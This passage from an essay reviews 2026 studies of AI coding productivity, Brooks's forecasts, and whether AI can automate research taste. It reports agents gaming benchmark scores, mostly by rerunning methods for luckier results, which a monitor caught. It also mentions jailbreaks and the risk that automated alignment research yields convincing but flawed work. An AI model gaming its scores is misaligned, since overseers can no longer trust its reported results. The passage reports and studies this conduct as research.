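Not all of that rise is due to AI, because other things changed at the company in the same months. So he and his colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of other developers there whose use of AI hadn't changed. Their main estimate was a gain of 1.46 times at the level of use reached in April 2026. Two stricter methods put the average gain at about 14 and 18 percent, and neither was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The researchers argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use. They also consider their results an upper bound for the industry, because the company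 was so favourable to AI.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that people were not splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the public target. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain in output. Adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022, and by a statistically uncertain 12 percent in older ones.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026). They matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier and followed both for 30 weeks. They then added up the effects of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone.

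| What they counted | Output after adopting all three, as a multiple of output before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 |

Productivity has therefore risen tenfold when measured in lines of code, but nowhere near that much when measured in finished software. Lines of code are the worst measure in the table, since AI tools tend to write longer code for the same job. Releases are also a flawed measure, because they come some time after the code and the data cover public projects, not companies' internal software. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new applications but no increase in how much people used them in their first three months.

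### Why more code brings so few releases

Demirer and colleagues explain the drop with a formula that resembles Brooks's ceiling. Each stage of the work takes in the output of the stage before, and people then have to review it, combine it or decide whether to release it. Suppose a tool multiplies the output of one stage by $A$ while people put the same effort as before into the next. The output of the next stage then rises by a factor of

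$$\left[\theta A^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}.$$

$\theta$ measures how strongly the next stage responds to a small increase in what it receives. If $\theta$ is 0.9, 1 percent more code produces about 0.9 percent more output. $\sigma$ measures how easily extra code can make up for missing human effort. Their data suggest that $\sigma$ is about 0.25, so $\rho$ is −3.

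As $A$ grows without limit, the factor approaches $(1-\theta)^{-1/3}$. With $\theta$ at 0.9, this is about 2.15, even if code takes no effort to produce. If $\sigma$ were 0.5, the limit would be $1/(1-\theta)$, or 10, which is Brooks's ceiling with $\theta$ in place of the accidental share. Part of the difference is that every hour saved is a gain in Brooks's formula, while human effort at the later stage is fixed in this one. Programmers who spend less time writing code can review more of it, so the real limit is probably higher than 2.15.

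The formula has no term for essence or accident, and the bottleneck need not be an essential stage. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull request volume rose 3.1 times while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times. Much of code review is checking that code faithfully represents a design, which Brooks counted as accidental work. The company had already begun to automate review. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to about 84 percent.

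Brooks would therefore have expected a gain of 1.3 or 2 times, but it isn't clear that his reason explains it. If review is the obstacle and most of it is accidental, better tools could increase the gain considerably even if people took just as long to decide what to build.

Brooks also said that no single development would bring a tenfold gain in reliability, and so far there is no sign of one. A study by He and colleagues found that developers withdrew merged changes about as often as before. Bennett quotes a 2026 report by CircleCI, a company that runs automated builds, in which 70.8 percent of attempts to merge changes into the main code succeeded, the lowest rate in over five years.

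The studies also disagree on who gains. Brooks had hoped that expert systems would give inexperienced programmers the accumulated wisdom of the best ones. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI writes 29 percent of new Python functions in the United States but has raised quarterly output by only 3.6 percent, with the benefit going to senior developers. In Demirer and colleagues' data, autocomplete raised commits by 85 percent among the least active developers and 21 percent among the most active. In a study by He and colleagues, there was no significant difference among engineers of different seniority, but managers, many of whom had shipped little code before, gained 86 percent. The managers' gain slightly supports Luu's point that tools lead people to take on work they would otherwise have left alone.

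What happens by 2032 depends on whether the gains come mainly from better models or from practice. Demirer and colleagues studied early users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They found that its effect on commits rose sharply after a stronger model came out in November 2025, and concluded that better models mattered more than practice. A separate study by He and colleagues found that gains grew as developers used AI more, but couldn't separate the effect of practice from that of better models. If the models matter most, these figures are already out of date, because both data sets end by April 2026 and stronger models have since come out.

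### Brooks's three conditions and a cheap score

Brooks's forecast about automatic programming has proved the least accurate of his forecasts, but the reasoning behind it may be more useful than the distinction itself. He thought automatic programming worked for sorting routines because they have few parameters, many known methods and explicit rules for choosing among those methods. He found it "hard even to imagine" how anyone could extend the technique to ordinary software, which rarely has such properties.

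Anyone can check these properties before a tool exists. The three machine learning cases suggest adding another, which is that a program can easily score how good an answer is without asking a person.

| | Gradients | Hyperparameters | Architectures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few parameters | No, but a short list of operations is enough | Yes, usually no more than about 50 | Only after someone lists the options |
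| Many known methods | One general method is enough | Yes, settings that worked before | Yes, published networks |
| Explicit rules for choosing | Yes, the rules of calculus | Few | Few |
| Cheap automatic score | Yes, finite differences | Yes, if training is cheap | Yes, for small networks |
| Result | Almost entirely mechanized | Mechanized within given ranges, though many people still tune by hand | Mechanized within given lists, only partly beyond them |

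Explicit rules explain why computing gradients was mechanized, but not why tuning was. Nobody could write down how Larochelle's team chose its learning rates, but tuning could be mechanized without such rules because each choice could be scored cheaply. The need for a cheap score also fits the places where mechanization slowed down. When a single training run costs millions of dollars, scoring is no longer cheap, and engineers go back to small models and theory.

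It also correctly predicts the result for data cleaning, which the label "accidental" does not. A program that fills in a blank in a payroll file cannot check the value it enters, because nobody has recorded the correct one.

When language models began to write ordinary software, the code that programmers had published provided an enormous library of known methods, and small pieces of code could be scored automatically by running tests. Software still had many parameters and lacked explicit rules. It is much harder to score whether a release is worth making. This would help explain why AI has increased the amount of code much more than the number of releases, though the human bottlenecks in Demirer's model also explain it.

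All of this is also hindsight, and being able to score results quickly is not enough by itself. Programs have always been able to tell who won a game of Go, but none beat one of the world's best players until 2016. Scoring speed also depends on the machines of the day, so this predictor changes with the tools, much as "essential" does in the tool-relative view. Its advantage is that people can forecast scoring time. If one training run takes ten hours, 60 trials take 25 days on one machine. If machines double in speed every two years, the same search takes about three days six years later. Someone could have made that calculation in 2007 to estimate roughly when automatic tuning would become practical, which they could not have done by classifying the work as "accidental".

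### Routine tasks and the left turn

Economists have a similar distinction and have tested it on many more jobs. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, call a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit rules, and nonroutine if people don't understand the rules well enough to write them down. Deriving a gradient is routine in this sense, although the mathematics takes years to learn, while tuning a network in 2007 was nonroutine.

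Their evidence comes closer to a fair test than Brooks's. They used ratings of what workers do in each occupation, which examiners at the US Department of Labor had made for other purposes. The data covered the whole economy from 1960 to 1998, and jobs that stayed the same counted as much as jobs that changed. Industries that adopted computers faster also shifted away from routine tasks faster. However, the economists decided afterwards which ratings stood for routine work, so the labelling was not entirely blind.

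The division between routine and nonroutine work did worse as a forecast. Autor, Levy and Murnane gave truck driving as an example of nonroutine work that computers had little prospect of taking over. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), Levy and Murnane argued that so many factors affect a driver's decision when turning left across oncoming traffic that it is hard to imagine anyone discovering the rules that would reproduce it.

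Early results seemed to support this. In March 2004 the US defence research agency DARPA held a desert race for driverless vehicles over a course of about 140 miles, and the best vehicle covered less than eight. The next year, five vehicles finished a similar course. By 2010 Google was testing driverless cars on public roads, with a person ready to take over, and since 2020 its sister company Waymo has carried paying passengers in Arizona with nobody at the wheel.

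Levy and Murnane were right that nobody could write down all the rules for a left turn, but they wrongly assumed that a self-driving car would need them. Engineers could train much of the system on examples instead. Brooks made the same mistake about ordinary software, in almost the same words, when he treated his inability to imagine a method as evidence that none would appear. But Levy and Murnane were also forecasting who would do the work, and people still do most of the world's driving more than twenty years after *The New Division of Labor*.

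In *The Future of Employment*, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne (2013) tried to repair the division after news of driverless cars. They replaced the test of explicit rules with three obstacles to automation: handling objects in untidy surroundings, creativity and social skill. With a group of machine learning researchers, they labeled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, then used a statistical model to extend the labels to about 700. They concluded that 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two.

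*What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (Georgieff and Milanez, 2021), an OECD study, tested a later measure built on the same idea against employment in 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. Employment had grown in the high-risk occupations, but less than in the low-risk ones. The labels were therefore somewhat useful for ranking occupations, but they did not identify work that was about to disappear.

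Employment is also a poor measure of what machines have taken over. Frey and Osborne rated application software developers as low risk. At the company that He and colleagues studied, that rating held up as a forecast about jobs but not about who would write the code. By April 2026, the company had more developers submitting code than before, but about 90 percent of pull requests were labeled as created by AI.

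## Choosing questions and judging results as the present remainder

The companies that build the leading AI systems describe the work left for their own researchers in similar words. OpenAI wrote in its post *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that people "still set our research priorities". They also choose which ideas and findings are worth following up, and make the decisions about scaling up, pausing or releasing a system. It also announced an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

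In June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that people have an advantage, "for now", in "research taste and judgment". Their examples are "choosing which problems matter, which results to trust" and knowing when to give up on an approach.

OpenAI's sentence is about authority, so it would still be true if the company's models picked better projects than its staff, as long as the staff had the last word. Experiments could disprove Anthropic's claim, because it is about ability.

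### What the companies count

Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its research people still direct. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the company's model Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. The measurement uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation, that runs from AL0, no AI involved, to AL5, no people involved. "Leads" means AL4, where Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the work is at least AL3, where Claude does large pieces under close direction.

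According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic built the measure from Slack messages and other internal records, so the figure is the company's own estimate of what its product does. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor its key metrics.

Work at AL4 starts with somebody's prompt, so even if the 26 percent figure is accurate, it does not mean that Claude chooses a quarter of Anthropic's research questions. The system would identify the problem itself only at AL5, and Anthropic says Claude has not reached that level in any area it measured.

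OpenAI sorted the text its agents produce by type of work and found that high-level planning is still a minimal fraction. That share is weak evidence, since a plan for a year of research can fit on one page while the code to carry it out fills thousands. OpenAI's figures on how often people intervened are more useful. Over the last six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

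"Taste" covers several jobs, and none of these figures measures them separately. Researchers have tested four of these jobs: proposing ideas, predicting which experiment will work, designing a study, and judging whether a result holds.

### Ideas before and after anyone tries them

Chenglei Si and colleagues compared research ideas from a language model with ideas from human experts. Their system searched the literature, generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Experts who read the proposals without knowing their origin rated the model's ideas as more novel.

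The follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), tested whether those ratings predicted the quality of the finished research. Si's team recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them an idea to carry out, from either the model or the experts. Reviewers then scored the finished work. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (October 2026) lists how the average scores changed between proposal and result.

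| Score | Change for the model's ideas | Change for the experts' ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

The model's ideas scored higher on effectiveness as proposals, 6.00 to 4.83, but that lead disappeared once people had done the experiments. As finished work they scored lower, 4.13 to 4.78, though the difference is not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that the model's ideas were worse.

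The human judges also made mistakes. Experts who read the model's proposals overrated their effectiveness by almost two points, though on average they rated the human proposals about right. Perhaps they had learned to spot weak ideas as people write them, and the model's weak ideas looked different. The study dates from June 2025, and later models may propose better ideas.

### Ideas that a program can score

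In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents a setting where they could try ideas quickly. An alignment failure is model behavior that goes against its makers' intentions, such as agreeing with a user's mistaken belief or inventing claims that a source doesn't support. The team chose ten failures that public benchmarks already measure. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, trying each on a small model for about 30 minutes, and seeing the scores.

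The score for one benchmark $b$ was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{\text{optimum}_b - \text{baseline}_b}$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this number over three to five benchmarks. One low score reduces a geometric mean more than an ordinary average. A method that closes 50, 50 and 4 percent of three gaps averages about 35 percent, but its geometric mean is about 22 percent. A method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities didn't count.

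On all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on another benchmark the agents had never seen. The team also paid 28 researchers, who had each published on at least one of the failures, to spend up to eight hours developing an idea. They produced 30 ideas covering seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could revise theirs many times. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so it overstates their performance. Chen and colleagues argue that the result supports a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine those methods.

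Another experiment in the study is more relevant to taste. In thirty runs the agents started from a human researcher's idea, and in another thirty they chose their own direction. Both groups reached similar scores, so in this setting an experienced person's sense of where to start gave no measurable advantage. This doesn't show that human ideas are useless, since every run began with a survey of published research and the agents could drop the human idea after a fair try.

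The choice of benchmarks mattered, because when the agents worked against only one, their improvements didn't generalize. Somebody had to see that stopping one kind of jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards) doesn't make a model resistant to jailbreaks in general, and to collect several kinds.

Anthropic reports a similar result from a project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible outcomes. Agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

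### Predicting which experiment will work

When experiments are expensive, researchers need to guess their outcomes first. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025) tests whether AI systems can do this, using questions with known answers. A system reads descriptions of two competing ideas and predicts which will do better on a given set of benchmarks. General-purpose models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did no better than random guessing, even with a program that looked up relevant papers. A system trained for the task did better, and on natural language processing research it beat human experts, who scored at about chance.

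*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained on results from public leaderboards forecast at least as well as much larger general models. But the data cover only language tasks, and nobody has yet measured how much such a forecaster helps a project choose its ideas.

A forecaster doesn't have to be very good to be useful. Suppose a laboratory has 100 pairs of ideas, with one better idea in each pair. If it tests all 200 ideas, it finds the 100 better ones, or one for every two experiments. If it tests one idea from each pair at random, it finds them at the same rate. If a forecaster that is right 65 percent of the time picks the ideas, the laboratory finds 65 better ones in 100 experiments instead of 50. This 30 percent gain matters more when each experiment takes a month.

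Anthropic tested a smaller version of this skill, choosing the next step in an investigation. It found 129 moments in real sessions where a researcher had taken a detour, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026.

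Those were moments when the person had done badly. On 127 others, where the person's move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time. Taking the 64 and 20 percent at face value, a model would win half of all moments only if the person had gone wrong in about two-thirds of them. The trend is evidence of improvement, but the headline figure doesn't mean that models choose next steps better than researchers do.

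### Designing a whole study

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions that had no score. The questions came from two papers that human teams had submitted to NeurIPS but that were still unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The central question of one paper was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and can be controlled. The other was how to detect when the data given to TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables, no longer resemble the data it is working from. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, and paid access to graphics processors. Members of the human teams then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

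The agents did all the engineering. When four rented machines kept crashing, for example, an agent found the missing directory that was causing it. This surprised the project's collaborators, since 9 of the 11 who answered the question had expected the agents to hit errors they couldn't get past.

Both papers failed. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper got a 2 and the TabPFN paper got a 1, and neither grader thought the decision was close.

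The agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to those the human authors had started with. The agents did worse once those ideas ran into difficulty. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The TabPFN agent tested six approaches on small or artificial data and rejected them all within 14 hours. With 110 hours left before the original deadline, it wrote a paper arguing that no detector of this kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap". Neither agent spent half its budget for model use.

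To check whether the software around the model was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the company's own coding tool. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, but again its experiments were too small and it contributed nothing new. It did find real data to work with, whereas the earlier agents had relied mostly on artificial changes.

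Two papers are a small sample, and the graders were co-authors of the study who knew that an AI had written the papers. The team discloses that some of its core members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. It also told the agents to produce a paper and gave them no option of reporting failure, which may have encouraged the overconfident negative result. These are good reasons not to generalize far, but they don't explain why an agent with 110 hours left didn't start again.

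### Judging whether a result holds

The agents also had AI reviewers, including one that saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form. Over fifteen rounds, it never recommended acceptance. It found many of the faults that the human graders found later, such as hand-picked examples, but it listed them among minor complaints. The agents answered by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

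Both papers were bad, and a reviewer that rejects everything would have had the same record, so these results don't establish that a machine unable to produce good research can still recognize bad research. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence of another weakness, that reviews by language models focus on technical validity and discuss novelty less than expert reviews do.

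Part of the job is easy to check. In the CORE-Bench benchmark, a model must rerun a published study's code and confirm its numbers. According to Anthropic, models succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and scored near the maximum fifteen months later. The two rejected papers might well have passed such a test, because the agents supplied code to reproduce every result. But the graders disputed whether those results supported the conclusions.

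Chen's study shows how scores can be misleading. Of the 1,601 methods the agents tried, a monitor caught 39 that involved cheating. In 26 of these, the agent had rerun the same method hoping for a luckier score. A program given only the scores can't distinguish this from an improvement. Claude did the monitoring, but people had to decide that a lucky repeat doesn't count.

### Which parts have a cheap score

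Tuning became automatic once a program could score each choice without asking anyone. The same condition separates the jobs that make up research taste.

| Job | What scores it | What the score costs | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing ideas | Trying them | From 30 minutes of training to months of work | The benchmarks |
| Predicting outcomes | Results of past experiments | Very little, once someone has collected them | The benchmarks |
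| Designing a study | Expert review | Days of an expert's time | What evidence would answer the question |
| Judging a result | Rerunning the code, then further studies | Little for the code, much for the rest | How much doubt to accept |
| Choosing the question | Nothing that everyone accepts | No price to give | What is worth knowing |

"Choosing the question" can mean choosing a goal or choosing how to reach one. Suppose a laboratory has promised the clinic a network that misses fewer scans, and must choose between collecting more scans and training for longer. One of these will work better, whether or not anyone knows which, so the promise already determines the right choice. By the test used for the learning rate, this choice is accidental. Whether the laboratory should spend the year on scans or on blood tests depends on what it cares about, and no experiment on scans will reveal that.

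Researchers make both choices together, as Larochelle's team did in tuning, and call the skill "taste". A company that says people choose the questions could mean either choice.

### The case for a difference in kind

Unlike a bad learning rate, which shows up as a high error, a bad judgment about research may not show up at all. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis and colleagues make this argument about research into keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions. Much of that research consists of fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, so automating it could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if no system tried to deceive anyone. More trials wouldn't help, since each would pass the same flawed check.

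Chen's team concedes part of this. Some failures have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure, so agents have nothing to improve against, and someone has to notice the failure first. The two agent studies fit this argument, since agents running the same model did well when each attempt got a score and badly when they had to decide what would count as an answer.

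But the contrast doesn't prove a difference in kind. The projects also differed in length, and the agents in Kirgis's study made mistakes that have nothing to do with values, such as losing track of the deadline and ignoring a page limit. Better training could fix those mistakes. It might also teach agents to restart a failing project, a skill whose results people can observe.

### The case that it is the next to go

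Favaro and Clark suggest that taste may be one more ability that models lack for a time and then acquire, as they did with explaining jokes. Their main evidence is the rise from 51 to 64 percent in five months. They also argue that taste matters less than researchers like to think, because ideas on the scale of the Transformer arrive years apart and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

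The prediction studies support them on another point. Each completed experiment shows whether an idea worked, so people can train a forecaster on thousands of old results and use it to score new ideas. That would allow proposals to be scored quickly, which often isn't possible now. Forecasters don't have to be very accurate to match human reviewers, judging by how far Si's reviewers overrated the model's proposals.

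This case is convincing for forecasting results and for finding methods that raise a given score, but weaker for choosing what to measure. A forecaster trained on leaderboards learns to predict which method will win on a benchmark, but its training data contain nothing about whether doing well on that benchmark matters. A model could learn from funding decisions or citations which questions people tend to value, but someone would still have to decide whether to follow those preferences.

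### What each side expects by late 2028

Those who expect people's share of the work to keep shrinking have given dates. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though it would work under human supervision. Anthropic expects that, if current trends hold, AI systems in 2027 could handle tasks that take a person weeks. In March 2025 it told the US government that it expected systems at the level of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* doubts that forecast.

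Favaro and Clark describe three futures and think the evidence points to the one where AI development is largely automated but people still set directions and judge results. They treat systems that design their own successors as a further step that may or may not come.

The sceptics have given no dates. Kirgis and colleagues think that more time or money would have produced longer papers with the same faults, and they plan to repeat the test with newer models, including Claude Opus 5. If they are right about the cause, agents should keep improving on tasks that can be scored, but their papers on open questions should keep failing because the agents lack judgment. Favaro and Clark's view implies that the papers should begin to pass as the models improve.

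Repeating the test each year on new unpublished papers would show which is happening, particularly if it used more papers and graders who didn't know whether a person or an agent wrote the work. If agents did as well as human teams by October 2028, that would show that designing a study was never inherently beyond them. OpenAI could still truthfully write that people set its research priorities, because the test gives the agents their questions.
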